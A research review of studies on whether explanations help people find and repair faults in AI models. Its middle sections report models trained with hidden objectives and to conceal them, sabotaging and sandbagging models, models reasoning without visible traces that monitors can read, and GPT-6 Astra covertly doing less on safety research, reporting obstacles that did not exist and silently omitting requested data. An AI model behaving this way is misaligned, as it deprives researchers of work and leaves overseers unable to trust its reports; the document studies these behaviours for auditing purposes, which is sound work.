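According to a survey of seven providers by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed raw traces in their ordinary interfaces in March 2026, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries.

People find summaries easier to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, gave four groups of 25 people the same five questions and answers about overlapping events in people's lives. One group saw raw traces from DeepSeek R1. The second saw summaries of those traces in under 100 words, and the third saw explanations that another model had written after the fact. The fourth saw short traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts, so they were correct by construction.

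| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| "Consistent with the facts" | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but ratings in whole numbers don't have medians like 3.46, so they are probably means.)

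Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of text, and three of the four learned most from the raw traces that people disliked. The researchers conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and should give users separate explanations.

That advice suits a reader who wants to follow an argument, but perhaps not one looking for a fault, because a summary can leave out the step that went wrong, and an explanation written afterwards may never have included it. Participants in this study did not have to find a mistake. The paper also counts "consistent with the facts" as a measure of faithfulness, which readers cannot judge.

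### When nobody asks people to look for errors

People who read a chatbot's reply at home usually want an answer and haven't been told to inspect the reasoning. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people under conditions closer to these. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

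ChatGPT wrote the explanations. To get one for a wrong answer, the researchers asked it why that answer was correct, so the error they planted was the answer itself.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
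| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages each group's accuracy on the two kinds of answer. People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

Kim and colleagues stress that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right answers (11.0 points) than for wrong ones (4.6), so people who saw explanations were slightly more accurate. Sources helped more, because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the answer they were shown was wrong, people still answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link, compared with 24% if they didn't. That difference may partly reflect which people chose to open links.

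Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the model answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, a share of roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

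A visible contradiction makes some people less willing to accept a model's answer, and several participants described the Brazilian one exactly, but people still went along with the model seven times out of ten. In the study by Lim and colleagues, readers who knew there might be an error flagged more than nine in ten altered traces. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since the GPT-5 traces contained arithmetic that anyone could redo, but these readers probably caught more partly because they were told to look for errors.

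The effect of contradictions is uncertain because they occurred in only three questions, which may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so it is unknown whether people would have rejected right answers just as often if the explanations had been contradictory.

### From a wrong step to a missing ability

A reader can find every bad step in a model's reasoning without learning anything about what the model can't do. In the experiment with GPT-5, the model had solved every problem correctly in all six formats, and the researchers added the mistakes afterwards. A reader who spotted "58 − 23 = 37" would have located the error correctly, but would be wrong to conclude from it that GPT-5 is weak at subtraction.

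A person can infer a capability gap only by seeing the same kind of failure recur and seeing the model succeed when the missing ability isn't needed. Each participant in that study saw errors in only one problem, and the errors followed no pattern they could have discovered.

A mathematics student who tried ReasonDiag came a little closer to diagnosing a gap. In a 97-step calculation, she noticed that the computing steps had far more red marks than the others. She then traced the wrong final answer to a subtraction in which the model had to borrow one from the thousands column but never reduced the thousands digit. This explains that mistake well, but she would have needed to check other subtractions to learn whether it was a single slip or a general weakness in borrowing. The number of red marks didn't help much, because one early mistake can turn dozens of later steps red, and many of the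 marks are false alarms.

To plant a capability gap instead of a single mistake, researchers might take 40 reasoning traces, put an error in every subtraction that needs borrowing, leave the other arithmetic unchanged, and ask readers what the model can't do. None of the studies above did this.

Such a test would still assume that the model does its reasoning in the trace, which may not be true. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint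 test counted as faithful on other measures.

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with mathematics problems for a report published in December 2026. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models had only solved problems that would take about six minutes at most. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds more broadly that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the improvement to better base models and some changes in architecture, so the trend will probably continue.

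If a model can do the sum without the trace, a wrong step in the trace need not affect the answer, and an error-free trace may have little to do with how the model reached it. A reader could then check every line correctly and still miss the capability gap, much as people could miss it when a plausible explanation named colours the model had no access to.

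## Language models trained to have a hidden behaviour

Anthropic and others have trained faults into models themselves, rather than editing mistakes into reasoning traces, and then had skilled investigators look for the faults. These faults are tendencies, not missing abilities. A model that flatters everyone could give a frank answer but doesn't, whereas the colour-blind systems received no colour information. Many of the investigators are AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a series of steps. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence about ordinary users, but they do test what it takes to diagnose a modern language model.

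### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates replies during training in place of human raters. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, then to exploit some of those flaws. It also exploited others described only in the documents. The researchers also trained it to conceal its objective.

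*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reprints a background story for documents of this kind. In the story, reward models favour some odd behaviours, so chatbots end up putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. The reward models also give very low scores to replies that attribute a chatbot's behaviour to flaws in its training, so a model that pursues high scores would have a reason to hide what it is doing.

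Four teams had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause, without knowing the objective or the training method. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and all three found the objective. Their evidence came from searching the training data, from prompts designed to get past the model's usual replies, and from sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into components that people can often label. The fourth team could only send messages and read the replies, and did not find the objective.

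The fourth team lacked the most direct evidence, the training documents that described the reward-model flaws in plain English. Anyone who found those documents had much of the diagnosis. A team with only the model's replies might notice some strange recipes but would have to guess what connected them to the model's other habits. Only one team worked under these conditions, so its failure could partly reflect skill or luck. The team also lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

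The model's descriptions of its own behaviour were little help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a replica of the model 100 general questions about its behaviour, and its answers revealed only 2 of its 52 planted habits. Marks and colleagues found a way around the concealment by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out information missing from its answers as the assistant.

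### Telling saboteurs from sound models

All four teams examined the same defective model, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included sound models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage.

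An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations and wrote reports on the models. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify each model. He got all five right, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three models that were sabotaging and below 50% for the two sound models.

The agent's overall reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but the averages obscured this because all five models, including the sound ones, misbehaved in other ways. Bowman had to read the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour to find the other two.

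### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

AuditBench uses no human investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. In one behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. In another, it becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on, and in a third, it subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

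The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations that demonstrate it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives four models per behaviour.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. These are some of the results:

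| Extra tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper program has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper program has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper program supplies the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

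The first three tools worked only because a helper program ran them on a large scale. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. It did not try raw-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The best result also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents, raw-text completion found the behaviour more than 80% of the time. A model trained on thousands of reports about its own fault is likely to write something similar when it continues a text. A developer who introduces a fault by accident is unlikely to have also trained the model on 40,000 documents describing it. On models trained on demonstrations, with the stronger training against admission, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

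The agent misread good evidence from some tools. For the model that becomes increasingly peppy, the summaries directly described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent took it for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The clinicians who saw highlighted vertebrae had a similar problem.

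The success rates are generous in that an investigator with ten guesses can guess flattery and excessive deference for any chatbot, and both are among the 14 behaviours. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the agent would report a serious fault in a model without one.

Some models in the first version of the benchmark also had an accidental defect, which made them continue past the end of a reply and invent the user's next message. An investigator who reported this would have been right about the model but scored nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues traced the defect to a bug in the data for the stronger training method, where an average of 11.2% of the training examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

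### Asking the model what it learned

Before they were trained not to admit their hidden behaviour, some models described it when questioned. In the post that announced the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations on about 9%. The second figure is more interesting because those models had never read a description of what they do. After the stronger training, the rates were about 2% and 1%, though these two figures date from before the researchers corrected the bug.

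Shenoy and colleagues tried to recover such reports with what they call an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model:

1. They trained hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour.
2. They trained a single adapter on many of these copies at once, so that each copy, with the adapter attached, would describe its own behaviour when asked.
3. They attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on and asked them the same kind of question.

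With the adapter, the AuditBench agent found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. This comparison also predates the correction. The replica of Marks and colleagues' model admitted to 16 of its 52 habits instead of 2, but it never mentioned the objective behind them.

The adapter also caused many false reports. When the researchers attached it to a model with none of the behaviours the adapter was trained to report, the model still tended to report having some of them.

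One of their tests came close to the question of capability gaps. AISI had trained two models to sandbag, or deliberately do worse than they can, and earlier attempts to identify them had failed. With the adapter, these models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. This is a weak signal (d′ of about 0.56), and the models didn't correctly describe how they sandbagged.

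Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter on seven versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, each with a different hidden behaviour. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero across versions. Where it was close to zero, more than 95% of the reports described behaviours that the model didn't have. A user would have no obvious way to tell these from the correct ones, since both are fluent descriptions in plain English.

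Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model under investigation. They measure how the model's internal activity on its own training prompts differs from its activity on neutral ones, and train the adapter to maintain that difference while the model answers questions about itself. This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. But it requires the training data, and someone with the data could often find the behaviour by reading it. In one version, 30% of the training prompts began with the same strange marker and had replies in French. The method is more useful when the data doesn't make the model's behaviour obvious, and Kutsyk and Zieliński report that it also predicted harmful behaviour that had spread well beyond the training examples.

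### A model that held back without saying so

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes a case in which nobody had planted the behaviour. OpenAI staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions in AI safety research and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

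IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same technical content. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two.

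The researchers then removed more and more of the runs to see what accounted for the gap:

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any sign of ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 points |

The reduced effort seems connected to ethical doubts, even when Astra's reasoning trace contains no decision to do less. The doubts may not be the cause, because the last step may also have removed the kinds of task on which Astra did worst for some other reason. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research, but it has not established the cause. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, according to the passages quoted in thezvi's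 *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

Someone who saw only Astra's output could easily have diagnosed a capability gap, because the work was incomplete and the model gave a technical reason for it. In one case, a researcher asked for an export that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission in its summary. A reader who noticed the missing data would probably have blamed carelessness or a technical limit.

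However, this behaviour doesn't explain most of the unfinished work. Astra missed about 90% of checklist items in the safety version and 84% in the other version, so it would probably have missed most of them whatever the task was called. A user can't tell from a single failure whether Astra couldn't do the work or held back.

Watching for a pattern might not help either. The matched tasks show that Astra did not lack a skill that safety research needs, because it did more of the same technical work when only the description changed. But a user who saw Astra do worse on safety research than on similar work, and then saw another model succeed where Astra had failed, could reasonably conclude that it did lack such a skill.

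## Using explanations to repair a model

A user who wrongly blamed Astra's unfinished work on a missing skill might train it on more programming examples, and the gap would probably remain. An attempted repair can therefore test a diagnosis. If removing the suspected cause fixes the fault, the diagnosis was probably right. But people can also repair a model without diagnosing the fault, so a successful repair alone doesn't show that they understood it.

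### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known demonstration of explanations revealing a fault used a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used it to test LIME, a feature-attribution method, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example by hiding parts of a photograph, and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple linear model to those changes and displays the parts with the largest weights.

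The researchers trained the classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at the classifier's predictions for ten photographs. Eight predictions were right, but a husky in snow was labeled a wolf, and a wolf without snow was labeled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions again.

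| Students (of 27) | Before explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 | 25 |

The students had to name the fault themselves, which is harder than choosing from a list of four objects, as people did in the Space Invaders study. But 12 of them had already thought of snow after seeing two revealing mistakes, usually as one idea among several, so for them the explanations mainly confirmed a suspicion.

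No group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some of the 15 students who had missed the snow might have noticed it on a second look, especially since being asked the same question again suggests there is more to find. The study also didn't include a classifier without the defect, so a student who always suspects the background would have scored perfectly.

The paper gives no significance test. A paired test on the mentions of snow gives a p-value of at most 0.003, however many students switched in each direction. For the fall in trust, the p-value could be between 0.016 and 0.09, depending on how many switched, so the evidence for that change is weaker. At least one student named the snow and still trusted the classifier.

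### A retest with a no-explanation group

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the wolf test with separate groups, but asked participants to predict the classifier's answers rather than name its bias. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs shown without explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so someone who only recognised the animals would do no better than chance.

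One group saw no explanations. Another saw fake heat maps, which marked eye-catching parts of the picture and were unrelated to the classifier. The fake maps show whether people do better just because a heat map makes them pay more attention. Six more groups each saw a different kind of real heat map.

The researchers ran the same experiment on two other tasks. In one, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that look alike to a layperson. In the other, a standard image network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Each task had about 240 participants. The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, for four of the eight groups.

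| What participants saw | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Fake heat maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The benefit for the wolf classifier remained in a proper comparison. Three of the six methods were significantly better than no explanation, and Grad-CAM was better by 21 points. Three methods also helped with the leaves, though less, and none helped with the foxes.

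Colin and colleagues think heat maps didn't help with the foxes because a heat map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not which features of that part matter. Snow fills its own part of the picture, so highlighting it almost gives the answer. Highlighting a fox's ears doesn't show whether their size, shape or colour mattered. In support of this, the researchers found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But the study used only three pairs of classes, so something else about the foxes could be responsible.

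### Deleting words from a newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could repair a model. Their classifier sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". It correctly classified about 94% of the messages it had not trained on, partly by relying on accidental patterns in the data. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, which lacked these patterns.

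The repair went through three rounds:

1. Ten crowd workers each looked at ten messages, with the ten words that LIME considered most important to each prediction. They marked the words that the classifier should ignore.
2. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, which gave ten new classifiers.
3. Five new workers examined each of these, which gave 50 classifiers, and a further round gave 250.

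Three workers in sequence, each taking under four minutes, removed about 200 words, and accuracy on the web pages improved. The paper shows the improvement only in a graph. As a rough benchmark, a version the researchers cleaned by hand reached 69.0%.

Workers who saw messages chosen by the software improved the classifier more than workers who saw random ones. The software scored each word by how much it influenced predictions across the whole collection, then repeatedly picked the message whose explanation contributed the most important words not yet covered. Idahl and colleagues criticize most studies for not making participants find faulty cases themselves, and they name this procedure as the exception.

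Nobody in the experiment tried to clean the classifier without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and never noticed its serious problems. This suggests the explanations were necessary, but the earlier study had different participants and a different task.

The workers also needed very little insight into the classifier. They knew enough about religion to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with it. A worker could delete 60 such words without realizing that the model was relying on message headers.

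### Correcting an email sorter

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, measured both how well users repaired a model and how well they understood it. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. The classifier's fault was too little data, as it started with only five examples of each sport.

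EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a method simple enough to explain almost completely. The probability that a message d belongs to folder c is proportional to

Pr(c) × ∏ Pr(w | c)^f,

where Pr(c) is the folder's share of the training messages, and f is the number of times word w appears in the message. The program estimates the probability of each word as

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + F over all words).

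F is how often the word has appeared in that folder's training messages, and p is a small extra count, normally 1, that prevents probabilities of zero.

Users see this calculation in charts and text. For each message, a word cloud shows which words favoured which folder, a bar chart shows the sizes of the folders, and a line of text combines the two. Another chart has a pair of bars for every word the classifier uses. Dragging the hockey bar for "goalie" up raises p, as if the word had occurred more often in hockey messages. Users can also add or remove words and undo any change. Arrows immediately show which predictions became more or less confident.

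Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program. The other 37 could read messages and move them to the right folder, but saw no explanations and could not edit words. The table gives averages. F1 measures accuracy, accounting for both missed messages and wrong assignments, and a perfect score is 1.

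| | Labels only | Explanations and word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the words in use | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words from the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The explanation group did better with the classifiers that people worked on, despite labelling far fewer messages. But the program limited the classifier to ten words unless the user added more, which only the explanation group could do. Their classifiers ended up with about 36 words on average.

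The third row shows the results without this limit. The researchers recalculated them using every word in the messages each person had labelled and ignoring all the word edits, and the group without explanations came out well ahead. The explanation group's 47 labelled messages alone gave an F1 of 0.87, slightly better than the 0.85 they had reached by also adding, removing and adjusting about 60 words. Much of the benefit of their edits therefore seems to have come from making up for a restriction in the program.

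The edits were still useful to someone with little time or few messages to label. For the same number of actions, the group without explanations never had the better classifier. But the groups differed in both what they saw and what they could do, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed to this result.

To measure understanding, the researchers gave people three short messages about swimming and tennis and told them that a classifier had learned only from these. Participants then explained how it would sort 12 new messages. On words with no obvious link to either sport, the explanation group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group 2.8, which accounted for about three quarters of the explanation group's overall advantage. However, only the explanation group could see a chart of the classifier's words during the test. Both groups scored low on the effect of folder size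 (1.8 and 0.6 out of 8), although the explanation group had seen a chart of it with every message.

People who understood more also tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was only 0.28 and pooled the two groups. The explanation group scored higher on both measures, so a correlation of this size could appear even if understanding made no difference within either group.

### Switching off what a network has learned

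Naive Bayes has an adjustable count for every word, but a neural network has no such list. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, found a way for people to edit one anyway. Their networks turned each text into 30 numbers, called features, and a final layer used these to choose a class. The method has four steps:

1. For each feature, software collects the phrases in the training data that activate it most strongly and displays them as a word cloud.
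2. Ten crowd workers say which class the word cloud fits, if any.
3. If the majority answer differs from the class that the network uses the feature to support, the researchers switch the feature off by setting its weights in the final layer to zero.
4. They retrain the final layer on the original data and leave the rest of the network as it was.

A preliminary experiment on restaurant reviews tested whether people's ratings of features reflected how useful those features were to the network. Switching off the ten features that workers rated best made the network perform much worse, while switching off the ten rated worst slightly improved it. So the repair doesn't work merely because a network can function with fewer features.

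The researchers then tried the method on the newsgroup messages and web pages from the 2016 study, and on biographies of surgeons and nurses. A network trained on the biographies tends to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. The bias scores in the table measure how much the network's error rates differ between men and women, with 0 meaning no difference. All figures are averages over three networks.

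| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on newsgroup messages | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| F1 on religious and atheist web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Gender bias in false positives, biographies | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Gender bias in false negatives, biographies | 0.338 | 0.149 |

The same procedure failed on a classifier of abusive language that was biased against texts about women. The researchers switched off 12 features based on the workers' answers, and the gender bias increased.

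This happened because many features responded to phrases that combined abuse with a mention of women. Workers were told not to treat gender as evidence for either class, but they saw abusive words in the word cloud and reasonably answered "abusive". The biographies had the same problem with phrases such as "his surgical expertise". When one annotator instead removed every feature that involved gender words, the bias fell in almost every measurement, but F1 also fell by up to 4%.

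That annotator followed a rule written by researchers who already knew what was wrong. The crowd workers judged one word cloud at a time and were never asked what the network as a whole had learned. Their success on the web pages shows that they could recognise irrelevant words, but it is weaker evidence that any of them understood the fault.

### Why these repairs worked

In all three text systems, people judged ordinary words. Someone who sees "Posting" or the name of a frequent contributor in a list of reasons can tell that it is irrelevant even if they never suspected it, as long as the software picks an example that contains it. The spurious signals in X-rays were much harder to find, partly because a heat map of an untagged X-ray could not show the tag.

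The explanations were also close to what the models computed. EluciDebug displayed the terms of its own formula. The word clouds in *FIND* contained the phrases that determined each feature's value, and the results were less promising for a type of network where the clouds were only a rough guide. LIME is an approximation, but it recovered more than 90% of the important words in tests on simple models where those words were known.

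Studies disagree about how much this closeness matters. Baer and colleagues varied only the accuracy of the highlights on their line graphs. Participants whose highlights were always correct were, on average, predicting the simulated AI better than chance by the seventh of 20 practice rounds. Groups whose highlights were correct 85% of the time or less showed no clear sign of learning during practice. Colin and colleagues, by contrast, found that heat-map methods with better scores on a standard test of faithfulness were no more useful to people, and possibly less. Those methods also differed in how cluttered their maps looked, so the line-graph experiment better isolates the effect of accuracy.

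Finally, someone could check whether each edit had worked. EluciDebug's users saw the effect at once. In the other two studies, the researchers had to check the repaired models on data from a different source, because the usual check would have been misleading. Cleaning the newsgroup classifier by hand raised its accuracy on the web pages from 57.3% to 69.0% but lowered it on newsgroup messages from 94.0% to 88.6%. A developer who had only newsgroup messages would have concluded that the repair had made the classifier worse, and to collect better test data she would already have to suspect what was wrong.

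### Recent repairs of image and language models

A newer version of this idea uses concept bottleneck models, image classifiers that first score a picture for named concepts such as "hooked beak" or "forest", then choose a class from those scores alone. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to mark the concepts that such models should not use. One classification task was to tell water birds from land birds, where the background usually indicates the answer.

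Removing the marked concepts was not always enough. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst, averaged over the six people's repairs. The two models are PIP-Net, whose concepts are patches of training pictures, and Post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are words. MetaShift is another set of photographs with a known spurious signal.

| Worst-group accuracy | Original | Concepts removed | Removed and retrained |
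|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, PIP-Net | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| Birds, Post-hoc CBM | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% |
| MetaShift, PIP-Net | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| MetaShift, Post-hoc CBM | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% |

Post-hoc CBM had only 10 to 30 concepts and made little use of the helpful ones, so it got worse when the others were removed. After ordinary retraining, the problem returned in a new form, with "bamboo" and "water" replacing the deleted backgrounds. The paper's own method gives more weight to training pictures that break the pattern, such as a water bird on grass, and mixes images of the unwanted concepts into pictures that follow the pattern.

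The 51.9% figure had a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions. But the repair didn't depend on human insight into the model, since accuracy on the worst group of birds reached 58.3% when a language model marked the concepts from their names.

People have also repaired language-model classifiers by hand. *FIND* had warned that its method would take a lot of work on larger networks, which have many more features and where one feature can respond to several unrelated patterns. Sparse autoencoders, which also helped the auditing teams, ease this overlap by separating the patterns.

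In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), researchers trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They inspected its features, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession and switched them off, which almost eliminated its reliance on gender. Choosing 55 features automatically, using gender labels, worked no better. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results with a different way of finding the features. In both cases, the researchers who chose the features knew that gender was the problem.

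### Explanations compared with inspecting errors

A developer can try to repair a model by looking at its mistakes, so the practical question is whether explanations help more than that. Most recent work doesn't make this comparison. Enouen and Galhotra compared their method with other ways of retraining, but everyone who gave feedback saw the concepts, so the study doesn't show whether people could have done as well from the mistakes alone.

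In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) studied the quality of 713 people's corrections, but their study also lacked a no-explanation group. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked the face an image classifier had found, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the study could not test whether the corrections would repair a model.

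On average, the boxes that people confirmed or moved covered 76% of the face in one experiment and 78% in the other. The researchers consider this coverage good enough for repairing models. Whether the classifier's errors came early or late made little difference. However, some corrections would have done harm. On difficult photographs where the original box was exactly right, people's final boxes covered only 67% and 74% of the face.

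Correcting a model can also change how people see it. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who could correct a model trusted it less and thought it less accurate. According to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), the studies that found positive effects used more subjective tasks, where feedback brings the model closer to the user's mental model. In such tasks, a user can be satisfied because the model now fits her expectations, even if she didn't understand it before.

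The most direct comparison comes from robotics. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot that learns to carry a cup of coffee by watching people do it. It has to infer a weight θᵢ for each feature φᵢ of the task, such as the distance to a nearby laptop. The researchers model the probability of a demonstration τ as proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where βᵢ is how consistently the person attended to that feature. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations are equally likely whatever θᵢ is. They then can't show whether the person didn't care about the laptop or was just busy keeping the cup upright.

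The researchers' software looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then displays a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and the person demonstrates the task again with that in mind. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after reading such a sentence than after watching what the robot had learned to do or receiving no guidance.

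In the robot study, people given an explanation did better than people who watched the robot's behaviour. But the software had already worked out which feature was missing, and the explanation named it, so only the people who watched the robot had to diagnose the problem themselves. None of the classifier studies compared a group repairing a model from its explanations with a group repairing it from a well-organised display of its mistakes, even though a plain sorted grid of outputs had worked about as well as counterfactuals in the block-animal study.
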